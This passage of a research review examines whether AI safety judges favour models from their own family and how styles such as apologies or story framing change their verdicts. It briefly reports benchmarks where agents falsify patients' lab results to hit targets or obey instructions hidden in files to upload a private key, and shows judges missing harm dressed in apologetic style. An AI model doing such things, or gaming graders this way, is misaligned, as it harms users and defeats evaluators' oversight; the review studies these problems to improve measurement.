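The bias was almost as strong after a second round of training, but it was much weaker between models of the same family. A shared family name may therefore predict a judge's bias less well than the source of the rated model's training data.

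The bias also depended on how the student learned. The score was 23.6% when students trained on answers their teacher had written, but 5.2% when they trained on its choices between pairs of answers. Imitating the teacher's text therefore seems to pass on more of the bias than learning its preferences does. Mixing in text from other sources reduced the bias in proportion, but Li and colleagues found no safe threshold for the share of teacher-written text.

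The judges did about as well as guessing, or worse, at identifying their own students, while a small classifier trained for the task was right 82% of the time about which of the three teachers had trained a student. This fits the idea that a judge can favour features of a text without identifying where they came from.

Each score in the experiment combines results from two judges and two students, so it cannot show whether both judges favoured their own students or only one did. The effect also nearly disappeared for GPT-4o and Llama, which would be unexpected if a teacher's influence were the only cause. Those two teachers may write too similarly for either judge to favour one student's style over the other's, but the scores do not confirm this.

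Shared training data may also cause the effects behind the other explanations. A student model may copy its teacher's phrasing, which makes its text easy for the teacher to predict, and it may also copy its teacher's mistakes.

### Where the explanations make different predictions

Three kinds of test could help separate the explanations. The first rewrites every answer in a neutral style without changing its meaning. The second has judges grade models that resemble them but have no known connection to them. The third compares easy items with hard ones.

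| Explanation | After neutral paraphrasing | Similar but unrelated models | Hard items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-recognition | Bias falls | Favour only if the judge mistakes the text for its own | Bias need not depend on difficulty |
| Familiarity | Bias falls as the texts become equally predictable | Favour if the text is easy to predict | Bias may grow where quality is hard to assess |
| Shared mistakes | Little change | Favour if the model makes the same errors | Bias is concentrated on items the judge gets wrong |
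| Shared training data | Bias falls if it came from style, not if it came from beliefs | No favour without a hidden link in training | Depends on what the student copied |

Results on paraphrasing support more than one explanation, because rewriting answers to remove their style reduced the bias but left much of it. When Li and colleagues had a third model rewrite the students' answers in this way, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

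Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested judges on reading-comprehension questions that the judge had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly. Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms made judges more likely to pick the correct answer. Accuracy on these questions rose by three to seven points in four additional judges. The same kind of change had much less effect when a judge compared two other models' answers, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from making the text slightly worse.

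Mahbub and Feng then had the judge rewrite the rival's answer in its own style. If recognition or familiarity caused the bias, this should have reduced it, since both answers now looked like the judge's work. Instead, the bias grew. They concluded that once the styles matched, the judge chose the answer it agreed with, which fits the shared-mistakes explanation better. However, their human quality check mainly supports the synonym swaps, so the rewriting may also have made some of the rivals' answers worse.

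Style still influenced the stronger judges. When Mahbub and Feng attached an explanation the judge had written to the rival's correct answer, the three strongest judges became more likely to choose that answer, while weaker judges became less likely to.

Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models more the more similar those models were to them, even when they came from different developers. This counts against self-recognition as the whole explanation. But it is hard to establish that two models are unrelated. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between the models. A hidden connection in training could produce that overlap, so a cleaner test would use models whose full training history is known.

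The question is least settled for hard items, where uncertainty inflates apparent self-preference, so a test needs the control that Roytburg and colleagues used. If shared mistakes explained the bias, a judge would show no favour when its own answer and the control answer contained the same error. When Roytburg and colleagues matched errors in this way, their results stayed broadly the same, so shared mistakes probably do not account for all the bias that remained.

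Pombal and colleagues' results on programs sorted by difficulty are also inconclusive. GPT-5 favoured itself most on the harder programs, but GPT-oss-120B did not. Their measure of difficulty also averages over all the judges, whereas the shared-mistakes explanation concerns what a particular judge gets wrong. A proper test of that explanation would have each judge attempt the problems first, then check whether it favours its relatives mainly on the ones it failed.

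## Can a judge with no loyalty still treat families differently?

The explanations so far all depend on some link or likeness between the judge and the rated model, but a judge can also treat families unequally without either. Some developers' models write at length, some use many bullet points, and some apologise before they refuse. If one of these habits affects a judge's verdicts, the judge's error rates will differ between families with the habit and families without it.

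### How an apology can change a comparison

Suppose models A and B each give 1,000 responses, of which 200 are harmful. A apologises in 60% of its harmful responses and B in 10%. Suppose also that the judge misses 10% of harmful responses without an apology and 30% of those with one, and never flags a harmless response.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers with an apology | 120 | 20 |
| Missed by the judge | 36 | 6 |
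| Harmful answers without an apology | 80 | 180 |
| Missed by the judge | 8 | 18 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 156 | 176 |
| Reported harm rate | 15.6% | 17.6% |

A looks two points safer than B, although the two are equally harmful and the judge applies the same rule to both. In general, the false gap is

true harm rate × difference in apology rates × extra miss rate after an apology,

which here is 0.20 × 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.02. If A's true harm rate were 21%, it would still look safer than B, at 16.4%.

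If every judge in a study reacted to apologies in the same way, they would all understate A's harm rate by the same amount, and the error would cancel out when the difference of differences subtracted one judge's ratings from another's. If only one judge reacted to apologies and it happened to belong to A's family, the same calculation would show family preference.

### How recognisable are the families?

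Model families write differently. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on answers that GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3 gave to the same prompts. It correctly identified the source of 97.1% of new answers, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced the words with a placeholder and kept only formatting such as headings, bold text and bullet points, a classifier was still right 73.1% of the time.

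Asking every model for the same format does little to hide these differences. In a test with four smaller open models, asking for plain text lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 91.4%, and asking for no more than 100 words lowered it to 93.0%.

Models within a family are harder to tell apart, but they don't all write alike. Given an answer from one of four sizes of Qwen2.5, Sun and colleagues could identify the size 59.8% of the time, against 25% by chance. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace* (2026), a classifier choosing between two models from the same family was right 62% of the time for Qwen 8B and 14B, but 92% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

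The newest language models can recognise a developer's style without special training. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models, but it named the exact model for only 10.7% of texts. The ten models that Bai and colleagues tested a year earlier also had to name the exact model, and they did little better than chance.

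It also named the right developer for only 35% of texts from the other eight companies. The three strongest models in the study attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3 to Claude. Desai and colleagues consider this consistent with reports of distillation. A judge that reacts to Claude's manner might therefore react to these models too.

A recognisable style doesn't necessarily affect safety verdicts. One cue for Claude was that it puts spaces around its dashes, which is unlikely to make a judge overlook harm. A model's refusal habits matter more. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 200 harmful prompts to 16 models, counting versions with extra reasoning as separate models, and had GPT-5.5 classify the features of each refusal. The table shows some of the results.

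| Model | Refusals with an apology | Refusals that call the request wrong |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 4% |
| GPT-5.3 | 4% | 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 40% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0% | 10% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 61% | 72% |

The two Qwen models differ by 47 points in how often they apologise, so a model's family can be a poor guide to how often it does so. Apologies have nearly disappeared from the newer OpenAI and Anthropic models, so a judge's reaction to them may now matter less when comparing those two developers. These figures describe refusals. They don't measure how often the models apologise and then give a harmful answer, which the worked example depends on.

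Models also differ in how often they add warnings. *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* tested ten models on questions about back pain. Three added a health disclaimer to every answer to a text question, and the average rate was 82.8%.

### Early evidence that style sways judges

Researchers first measured these effects in judgments of general quality. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) asked judges for an overall preference and separate preferences on style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness. On average across four judges, the rated models' overall scores correlated at 0.999 with their style scores and 0.73 with their safety scores.

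That correlation doesn't prove that style determined the verdicts, since a judge that favored an answer for other reasons might also have rated its style highly. Most models also had nearly identical safety scores, so safety could have little effect on the ranking.

Feuer and colleagues' experiment with altered answers is more convincing. One model's score fell by 96% when they had its answers rewritten in an irritating, sarcastic tone, but by only 13% when they instead changed an important fact in each answer to make it wrong.

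### Apologies and other artifacts in safety grading

*Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) reports a similar experiment on safety. Eleven models from the Llama 3, Claude 3, GPT-4, Command R and Mistral families judged 2,303 pairs of responses to prompts about child sexual abuse, sexually explicit content, toxicity, misinformation and self-harm. For each pair, the judge picked the safer response or declared a tie.

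The researchers then altered the responses in five ways, which they call artifacts. They added an apology at the start, a fake authoritative source, or a closing offer of more help. They also had a model reword responses to make them longer without adding information, and swapped the order of the two responses.

In the first test, a judge compared each response with an altered copy of that response. The two were equally safe, so the right answer was always a tie. The score was the share of comparisons the altered copy won minus the share it lost. In the second test, the judge compared responses from two different models, and the researchers measured how much a model's win rate changed when they altered all of its responses.

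The table gives the results for apologies and order, in percentage points. A positive number means the judge favoured the apology or the response it saw first. The last column shows how often each judge agreed with trained human annotators about which response was safer.

| Judge | Apology, altered copy | Apology, win-rate shift | Order, win-rate shift | Agreement with humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
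| Llama 3 70B | 66 | 6 | 18 | 71% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48 | 12 | 4 | 66% |
| Command R Plus | −2 | 1 | 13 | 62% |
| Command R | −49 | −8 | 0 | 62% |
| Mistral Large | 39 | 1 | −12 | 68% |
| Mistral 8x7B | 40 | 5 | −1 | 65% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 46 | 4 | −16 | 70% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67 | 10 | −29 | 66% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 97 | 15 | −4 | 67% |
| GPT-4o | 83 | 13 | −15 | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 76 | 12 | −23 | 69% |

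Apologies had the largest effect in the first test. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the apologetic copy safer, while Command R tended to choose the copy without the apology. In the second test, the order of the responses had the largest effect and apologies the second largest. But order doesn't depend on a family's habits, and it doesn't matter when a judge grades one response at a time, so apologies are the greater concern when comparing families.

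The other artifacts mattered less. Adding a fake source lowered a model's win rate by up to 8 points, while longer wording and closing offers changed it by at most about 2 points. Earlier studies found that judges favour long answers, but those answers may also have contained more information.

The first test exaggerates the practical problem, because an apology is almost the only difference between the two copies. The second is more realistic, but it still adds an apology to every response from one model. If each apology had the same average effect, a 50-point difference in apology rates between two models would produce about half the shift, or 7 to 8 points with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. Random variation between runs moved win rates by less than one point.

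Agreement with humans did not guarantee robustness. Llama 3 70B agreed with the annotators most often, yet it strongly favoured apologetic copies. Command R Plus largely ignored apologies but had one of the two lowest agreement rates. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant point out that safe responses often begin with an apology, so a judge can agree with human labels by rewarding apologies instead of assessing harm. That shortcut fails when a harmful answer also begins with an apology. A robust judge can still be inaccurate, since one that always declared a tie would get a perfect score on the first test.

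### Output style and missed harm

In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) measured how many harmful responses four safety classifiers missed when grading them one at a time, which pairwise preferences don't show. They used 50 harmful and 50 harmless responses, and another model rewrote each one as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. Human annotators relabelled the rewritten versions, and their labels matched the original labels at least 99% of the time.

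| Classifier | Miss rate, original | Bulleted list | News report | Story | False-positive rate, original | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% | 14% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% | 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% | 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% | 6% |

The HarmBench classifier missed three times as many harmful responses when they read like stories. The test had only 50 harmful responses, so the increase was 12 misses, and each response changes the miss rate by two percentage points.

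These error rates could make two equally harmful models look different. Suppose each has a true harm rate of 30%, but one writes like the original responses and the other always writes in a storytelling style. HarmBench would give harm rates of 41.8% for the first and 29.0% for the second, while Llama Guard 3 would give 37.2% and 42.0%, so the two classifiers would rank the models in opposite order. Real families are unlikely to differ this much in style, so this is closer to an upper limit than a typical case.

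Unedited outputs show a similar problem. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that judges validated on one model's outputs did worse on those of other models, and attributes this to differences in language. But the content also differs between models, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of style. Testers often can't notice the problem because, as *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out, studies of attacks rarely check a judge's accuracy separately for each rated model.

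### A newer test with mostly small effects

In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) took 300 harmful replies and 300 refusals from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Vicuna and Llama 2, and added a fixed passage before or after each one without changing the reply itself. Their eight judges included a keyword search and GPT-4o mini with two sets of instructions. They counted how many correct verdicts changed and compared this with how often each judge contradicted itself on identical text.

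Passages that changed only the tone, such as disclaimers or moral reflections, had little effect on most judges' verdicts. They altered 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts, 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's, and at most 0.6% for any other language-model judge. Some passages made judges stricter. For example, a disclaimer led Claude Haiku 4.5 to catch ten harmful replies that it had previously missed.

Passages that also made a claim had larger effects on some judges. When a brief refusal came before the harmful text, GPT-4o mini passed 19.9% of the harmful replies it had caught before, but Claude Haiku 4.5 passed only 0.4%. A claim of educational purpose led Llama Guard 4 to pass 12.3%. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard-20b never changed more than 1.2% of its verdicts, which was within its normal inconsistency.

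If the true harm rate is 20% and two models differ by 50 points in how often they use such a passage, then by the formula from the worked example, the false gap from GPT-4o mini's reaction to the brief refusal would be about 2 points. The gap from its average reaction to tone alone would be 0.2 points, and the gap from Claude Haiku 4.5's reaction to the refusal would be almost zero.

Style can also cause false alarms, which matter most when models are fairly safe. When Zhou and colleagues added a moral lecture to refusals, GPT-4o mini with the stricter instructions wrongly flagged 2.3% of those it had previously passed. This result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. If the effect is real and only 5% of responses are harmful, a 50-point difference in how often two models lecture would create a gap of about 1.1 points between their measured harm rates.

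The same brief refusal changed GPT-4o mini's verdict on 39% of Vicuna's harmful replies and 26% of Llama 2's, but only 8% of those from each GPT model. The OpenAI judge therefore missed more harm from other developers' models, which is the opposite of family preference. The cause is unclear, because the effect also varied by topic, from 46% for disinformation to zero for malware, and the models' replies may have differed in other ways.

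Style clearly changes some judges' error rates, but Zhou and colleagues could not establish whether it changes which model family looks safer. The language-model judges rated between 93% and 100% of each model's harmful replies as unsafe, so the ranking was unstable even before the researchers added any stylistic changes.

### Is tone part of safety?

A judge that reacts to tone may not be making a mistake, depending on the rubric. A contemptuous reply to someone considering suicide could do harm even if it contains no dangerous information, and a medical answer may be safer with a warning.

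If the rubric requires warnings or a caring manner, a family that provides them is safer by that standard, and the judge should reward it. If the rubric covers only whether the response gave harmful content, a judge that misses more harm after an apology is making an error, because the user can still read and use the rest of the response.

A broad question such as "Which response is safer?" leaves this choice to the judge. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked essentially that, so a slight preference for apologetic copies might be defensible. A preference as strong as GPT-4 Turbo's is harder to defend, because the apology said that the chatbot could not respond, yet the full original response followed. Zhou and colleagues asked more explicitly about content. Human annotators checked 100 of the changed verdicts, confirmed 90 as judge errors, and attributed the other ten to wrong labels in the original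 dataset.

A content-only rubric helps, but it may not make a judge ignore tone. Zhou and colleagues cut GPT-4o mini's errors after the brief refusal from 19.9% to 1.7% by using a shorter rubric that asked only about specific, usable harmful content. The longer rubric had also told the judge to ignore tone, so that instruction alone was not enough. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 judges and found that the judges rarely changed their evaluations when the stated definition of safety conflicted with their existing one.

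To check whether the rubric excludes tone, a tester can add apologies or disclaimers to a sample of each family's responses and grade them again to see whether the scores change. If tone is relevant to the test, the tester can score it separately, as Vishnubhotla and colleagues did for warnings, so that politeness cannot offset harmful content.

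## What has been found when judges rate safety across families?

About a dozen safety studies have checked whether a judge grades models from its own family more leniently. Most found a small effect or none, and a few found larger ones. Several others used tests that could not have detected the bias. Many of these checks appear in short appendices where researchers examine a judge they had already chosen, so their quality varies a lot.

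Five of the studies concern health, distress or children. *aipsy-judge* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) had judges grade replies to people in emotional difficulty, and *DistressBench* (2026) covers support for people in crisis. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests AI counsellors for harmful remarks. *IndoNutriQA* (2026) covers nutrition advice in Indonesian, and *CAREBench* risks to children.

Three studies test AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. ODCV-Bench (Li and colleagues) tests whether agents break rules to hit a target. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they obey instructions that an attacker has hidden in files, and *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether they hold back when they should not act.

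The other four grade conversations or answers. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) looks at honesty, manipulation and similar behaviour, and *BMMS* (Rhodes and Singer, 2026) checks whether models follow written policies. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) rates social bias, and *ADVERSA* (2026) rates how models respond to repeated attempts to wear down their safeguards.

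| Study | Judges checked | Models rated | Outcome | Effect on the judge's own family | Could the test detect a bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeman and Keeman | Gemini, GPT, Claude | One from each judge's developer | Psychological safety | Raw gaps of +0.99, −0.12 and −0.12 points | Only after correcting for severity |
| Li and colleagues | Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude | 12 | Misconduct by agents | 7.4, 6.5 and 3.5 points more lenient; Claude 1.5 points stricter | Large effects only, and not for Claude |
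| Nguyen and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | About 20 | Agent obeys an attacker | 2.4 points more lenient | Probably, but no interval |
| *CAREBench* | Claude, Gemini, GPT | Several families | Acceptable or not | Modestly more lenient | Yes |
| *DistressBench* | Claude, Llama, Gemini | 25 | Crisis support | Between −0.009 and +0.012 | Yes, above roughly 0.05 |
| Petrova and Burden | Claude | 24 | Aligned behaviour, 1 to 5 | About zero | Above roughly 0.25 points |
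| Rhodes and Singer | Claude | 8 | Compliance, 0 to 1 | Small, with no consistent direction | Large effects only |
| *IndoNutriQA* | GPT-4o mini | Four from OpenAI, plus others | Nutrition advice | 0.125 points more lenient, not significant | Large effects only |
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Knowing when not to act | Within the range of outside judges | Not separately from severity |
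| *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | Social bias | Similar to an outside judge | Large effects only |
| *MHSafeEval* | GPT-4o mini | 8 | Harmful counselling | Unknown | No |
| *ADVERSA* | Claude, Gemini, GPT | The same three | Giving in to an attack | Unknown | No, too few conversations |

### The largest reported effect

Keeman and Keeman wrote 20 conversations about mental health, companionship and coaching. Each begins calmly and becomes riskier, for example when the user reveals a crisis or grows dependent on the chatbot. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each went through every conversation five times, producing 1,000 messages per developer. GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then graded all 3,000 messages from 0 to 5 on six criteria. The overall score was a weighted average of the six, with crisis handling and empathy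 counting most.

Gemini gave Google's messages an average of 4.14, while the other two judges gave them 3.16. Keeman and Keeman report this gap of 0.99 (before rounding) as Gemini's self-preference. GPT and Claude each scored their own developer's messages about 0.12 lower than the other judges did, which the researchers call mild self-criticism.

But these gaps also reflect how harshly each judge scores in general. Gemini's average score over all 3,000 messages was 4.56, compared with 4.05 for GPT and 3.67 for Claude. Keeman and Keeman's most alarming example also shows general leniency rather than family bias. A user is holding blades, and the model replies warmly but does not escalate, offer resources or involve the parent who is present. Gemini gave this reply, which came from Anthropic's model, 5 out of 5 for both crisis handling and empathy.

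The published averages are enough to calculate the difference of differences. Across all the messages, the other two judges averaged 3.86, so Gemini was 0.70 points more generous overall. Each developer supplied a third of the messages, so 0.70 is the average of Gemini's gaps on the three developers. Its gap on Google is 0.99, so its gaps on the other two must average

(3 × 0.70 − 0.99) / 2 = 0.56.

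Gemini's extra generosity towards Google is therefore 0.99 − 0.56 = 0.43 points, less than half the reported figure.

By the same calculation, Claude favoured its own family the most of the three judges, even though it scored Anthropic's messages 0.12 points lower than the other judges did. Its scores were 0.64 points below theirs overall, so they must have been about 0.89 points below on messages from other companies. The gap between 0.89 and 0.12 is a relative preference of 0.77 points for Anthropic's messages. The corresponding figure for GPT is −0.08.

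Keeman and Keeman also report that Claude gave Google's messages an average of 2.68. With that number, readers can calculate the gap between each judge and the other two for every developer, to within about 0.02.

| Judge | Google's messages | OpenAI's messages | Anthropic's messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | +0.99 | +0.69 | +0.43 |
| GPT | +0.23 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Claude | −1.21 | −0.58 | −0.12 |

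Much of Claude's 0.77 favour towards Anthropic comes from its harsh ratings of Google's messages, which Keeman and Keeman attribute to the messages' gentle style. The figure falls to 0.46 when the comparison uses only OpenAI's messages. Excluding every judge's ratings of its own family from the comparison gives about 0.3 for Gemini, 0.8 for Claude and −0.4 for GPT.

All of these corrections assume that a judge's leniency is constant, but this assumption fails near the top of the scale. Gemini gave other developers' messages an average score of 4.77. If the overall score is capped at 5, as the six criteria are, Gemini could have scored those messages at most 0.23 points higher on average.

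The result for Gemini changes when its deductions are expressed as a percentage of the other judges' deductions. On other developers' messages, Gemini deducted 0.23 points where the other judges deducted 0.79, or 29% as much. On Google's messages, it deducted 0.86 where they deducted 1.84, or 47% as much. By this measure, Gemini was relatively strict with its own family, so the evidence that it favoured Google depends on how leniency is modelled.

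Claude's favour towards its own family depends less on this choice. Claude deducted about twice as much as the other judges from other developers' messages, but only 1.2 to 1.5 times as much from Anthropic's (the exact ratio cannot be calculated from the published figures). The study's data are therefore better evidence that Claude favours its own family than that Gemini does, which is the reverse of the headline result.

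That evidence is weak because the 3,000 messages come from only 20 conversations and the gaps have no confidence intervals. The gaps also don't show which judge was right. Claude may have noticed real faults in Google's messages that the others missed.

A psychologist's scores for 173 messages could help settle this, but Keeman and Keeman do not break them down by developer. Across all developers, Claude was stricter than the psychologist on every criterion. Gemini was 1.89 points more lenient than the psychologist on crisis handling, though the psychologist scored only about 11 messages on that criterion.

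### Misconduct by AI agents

ODCV-Bench gives an agent a job, a performance target and a rule that conflicts with the target. In one scenario, the agent must invite at least 50 eligible patients to join a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 in the database qualify. The agent can report the shortfall or alter the other patients' laboratory results.

Li and colleagues compared each of four judges with the median of the other three, first on the judge's own runs and then on all other runs. The table shows how far the misconduct rate each judge reported differed from the others', in percentage points. A negative number means the judge was more lenient.

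| Judge | On its own runs | On other models' runs | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | −3.8 | +3.6 | −7.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | −2.5 | +4.0 | −6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −5.0 | −1.5 | −3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0 | −1.5 | +1.5 |

The raw gaps here also need to be corrected for each judge's severity. Gemini had the largest raw gap on its own runs, but it was also slightly lenient towards other models. Grok and GPT-5.5 were stricter than the other judges towards all models except themselves.

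Differences of this size could matter when comparing models. Li and colleagues measured misconduct rates of 21.2% for GPT-5.5 and 25.0% for GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu. If GPT-5.5 had been the only judge and had treated GLM-5.1 as it treated other models on average, the gap would have grown from about 4 points to about 10.

However, each judge graded only about 80 of its own runs. Grok's 3.8 points are a net difference of three runs, GPT-5.5's 2.5 points are two, and Gemini's 5.0 points are four. Li and colleagues did not test the differences for statistical significance.

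Claude's result is weak evidence about whether it favours itself. The other judges found no misconduct in any of Claude's 80 runs, so Claude could not have been more lenient than they were. It appears strict towards itself only because it was slightly lenient towards other models.

Li and colleagues leave a judge out when scoring its own runs, but found that including it would change only 6 of 318 verdicts and none of the rankings. This measures how much one biased judge would affect the combined verdict, not how biased that judge is. A lenient judge cannot change the verdict when the other three all find misconduct, and in all six verdicts that would change, the other three had split two to one.

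In one of the six cases, Grok faced the clinical-trial scenario. GPT-5.5 and Claude rated its conduct 4 out of 5 for severity, while Grok and Gemini rated it 0. Li and colleagues note that all six verdicts would change in the lenient direction, but their scoring rule makes a lenient change more likely. If two judges give 0 and two give 3, the median is 1.5, which counts as safe.

### Agents that obey an attacker

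Nguyen and colleagues hid instructions in the files and program output that agents read while working, such as a comment telling the agent to upload a private security key. GPT-4o mini judged whether the agent had obeyed in each run. To check its judgments, the researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 2,996 of the same runs.

As a judge, GPT-4o mini gave GPT agents a compromise rate 1.0 point lower than the other judges' average, but gave all other agents a rate 1.5 points higher. The difference, 2.4 points when calculated from unrounded figures, is its extra leniency towards its own family. Nguyen and colleagues treat this as a real remaining bias, though they give no confidence interval.

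In the study, a program also looked for traces of a successful attack, such as a changed password file, which provides a rough check that does not depend on other judges. GPT-4o mini reported more compromises than the program did, by an average of 2.5 points for the five GPT models and 4.8 points for the other 14. The 2.3-point difference is close to the estimate from the three judges.

That match may be partly luck. Among the GPT models alone, the gap between judge and program ranged from −7.0 to +9.3 points. The judge and the program also measure different things, since an agent can start to follow a hidden instruction without leaving the trace the program checks for.

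Compromise rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9% across the models, so a bias of 2.4 points would leave most of the ranking intact but could reorder close pairs. GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 tied at 8.4%, and adding 2.4 points to GPT-5 Nano's rate would rank it as less safe. But an average correction can be wrong for a particular model. By the program's count, GPT-5 Nano was safer, with a rate of 5.6% compared with 8.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

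GPT-4o mini's general accuracy was a bigger problem. In a human-labelled sample, it missed 24 of the 60 runs in which the agent had obeyed the attacker. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately included many runs in this sample on which the judges disagreed, so its usual miss rate is probably lower. They do not report the misses by family, which would show whether the judge missed successful attacks more often when the agent was a GPT model.

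### Studies that found little or no favour

The best evidence against a general bias comes from *DistressBench*, in which Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rated 25 models. The researchers adjusted for each judge's leniency and each model's quality, then examined the difference that remained when a judge rated its own model. Having 25 models let them estimate each judge's leniency much better than a study with only three could.

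The remainder was +0.012 for Claude, −0.009 for Llama and −0.004 for Gemini. Across all pairs of judge and model, the typical remainder was 0.016, and the largest for an unrelated pair was 0.058. Fitting the statistical model removes about a third of any favour towards a single rated model from the remainder, so Claude's true figure may be nearer 0.019, which is still small.

Llama 4 Maverick scored its own responses much higher than the other judges did, but it scored every model leniently. It gave itself the lowest score of the 25.

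Petrova and Burden used Claude Opus 4.5 to grade 24 models in situations that pressured them to misbehave. In one, a user who claims startup experience presses the model to polish a business plan that loses money on every customer. Claude models took the top two places. Because a Claude judge might have favored them, the researchers had GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro rescore about 450 transcripts.

Claude rated Claude models 0.34 points higher than other models on the five-point scale. GPT-5.2 rated them 0.39 points higher and Gemini 0.35, so Claude favored them no more than the outside judges did. After adjusting for how each judge used the scale, Petrova and Burden estimated the remaining bias at 0.01 points.

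Favouritism by the outside judges is unlikely to explain this result. If GPT-5.2 overrated GPT models, its scores would show a smaller lead for Claude models, and the Claude judge would look more biased by comparison.

The estimate of 0.01 is imprecise. If the transcripts were spread evenly across the 24 models, only about 56 came from Claude models. Given how closely the judges' scores correlated, the uncertainty would be about 0.25 points in either direction. Claude 4.5 Opus led GPT-5.2 by only 0.12 points in the full ranking, so the test cannot rule out a bias large enough to affect that comparison. Petrova and Burden do not report whether GPT-5.2 or Gemini favoured their own families.

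Rhodes and Singer found a similar pattern when Claude Opus 4.5 graded how well models followed rules from company policies, financial regulations and other documents. They rescored 1,732 responses with a Google judge and 940 with an OpenAI judge. One model's compliance score, on a scale from 0 to 1, varied by as much as 0.216 between judges. But only two models, which were 0.02 apart, swapped places in the ranking.

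If the Claude judge had been favouring Claude models, their scores should have fallen relative to other models' scores under the outside judges. Claude Haiku's relative score instead rose by 0.008 under both. Claude Sonnet's fell by 0.017 under the Google judge and rose by 0.045 under the OpenAI judge. The largest drop was for Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash, whose relative score fell by 0.124 under the Google judge.

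These are averages across many kinds of rules, and Rhodes and Singer left out 88 rules because testing them would have meant asking for prohibited content. The result is therefore better evidence about following policies in general than about recognising dangerous material.

*IndoNutriQA* separates a judge's general leniency from favouritism towards its own developer's systems, but it covers too few models to establish whether there is favouritism. GPT-4o mini scored other developers' systems 0.186 points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5 did. The gap was another 0.125 points wider for OpenAI's systems, but a difference at least that large would arise by chance about a third of the time (p = 0.34). Only four of the systems came from OpenAI, and the researchers say their test could have missed a real effect. On the safety criterion alone, GPT-4o mini was, if anything, harsher on OpenAI's systems.

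*CAREBench* had far more data, with about 7,500 verdicts from its three judges, and found the modest own-family leniency described earlier. The researchers compared the models' failure rates under each judge alone and under several ways of combining the judges. The comparisons between models mostly stayed the same, except when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only judge. Gemini was also the least consistent of the three judges and agreed least with human labels.

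### Tests that could not have found the bias

Some reassuring results come from tests that provide little evidence about favouritism. *MHSafeEval* used GPT-4o mini to decide which remarks by AI counsellors were harmful, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judge the same remarks. The researchers expected the two judges to agree more often about OpenAI models if GPT-4o mini favoured those models. The judges agreed on 60.3% of GPT-3.5's remarks and 61.9% of Gemini 2.5's, so the researchers saw no sign of favouritism.

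But favouritism would tend to lower agreement, because GPT-4o mini would pass remarks that the outside judge flagged. Agreement rates also don't show which judge was more lenient. Suppose the judges disagree on 40 of 100 remarks. GPT-4o mini may have been more lenient in all 40 cases, or in only 20. Agreement is 60% either way, but only the first pattern suggests that GPT-4o mini was more lenient towards the model overall. To test for favouritism, the researchers would need to count, for each family, how often each judge flagged a remark that the other passed.

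For five of the eight counsellor models, the judges agreed about as often as expected by chance, so the choice of judge could change those models' harm rates considerably for reasons unrelated to family.

Liu and colleagues compared three judges' scores for one model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It scored 52.6% with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 as the judge, and 51.2% and 55.2% with judges from other developers. The OpenAI judge's score fell between the other two, which rules out a very large bias. But without the same comparison for other developers' models, we can't tell whether GPT-5.4 is a strict judge that favours its own family, which could produce the same result.

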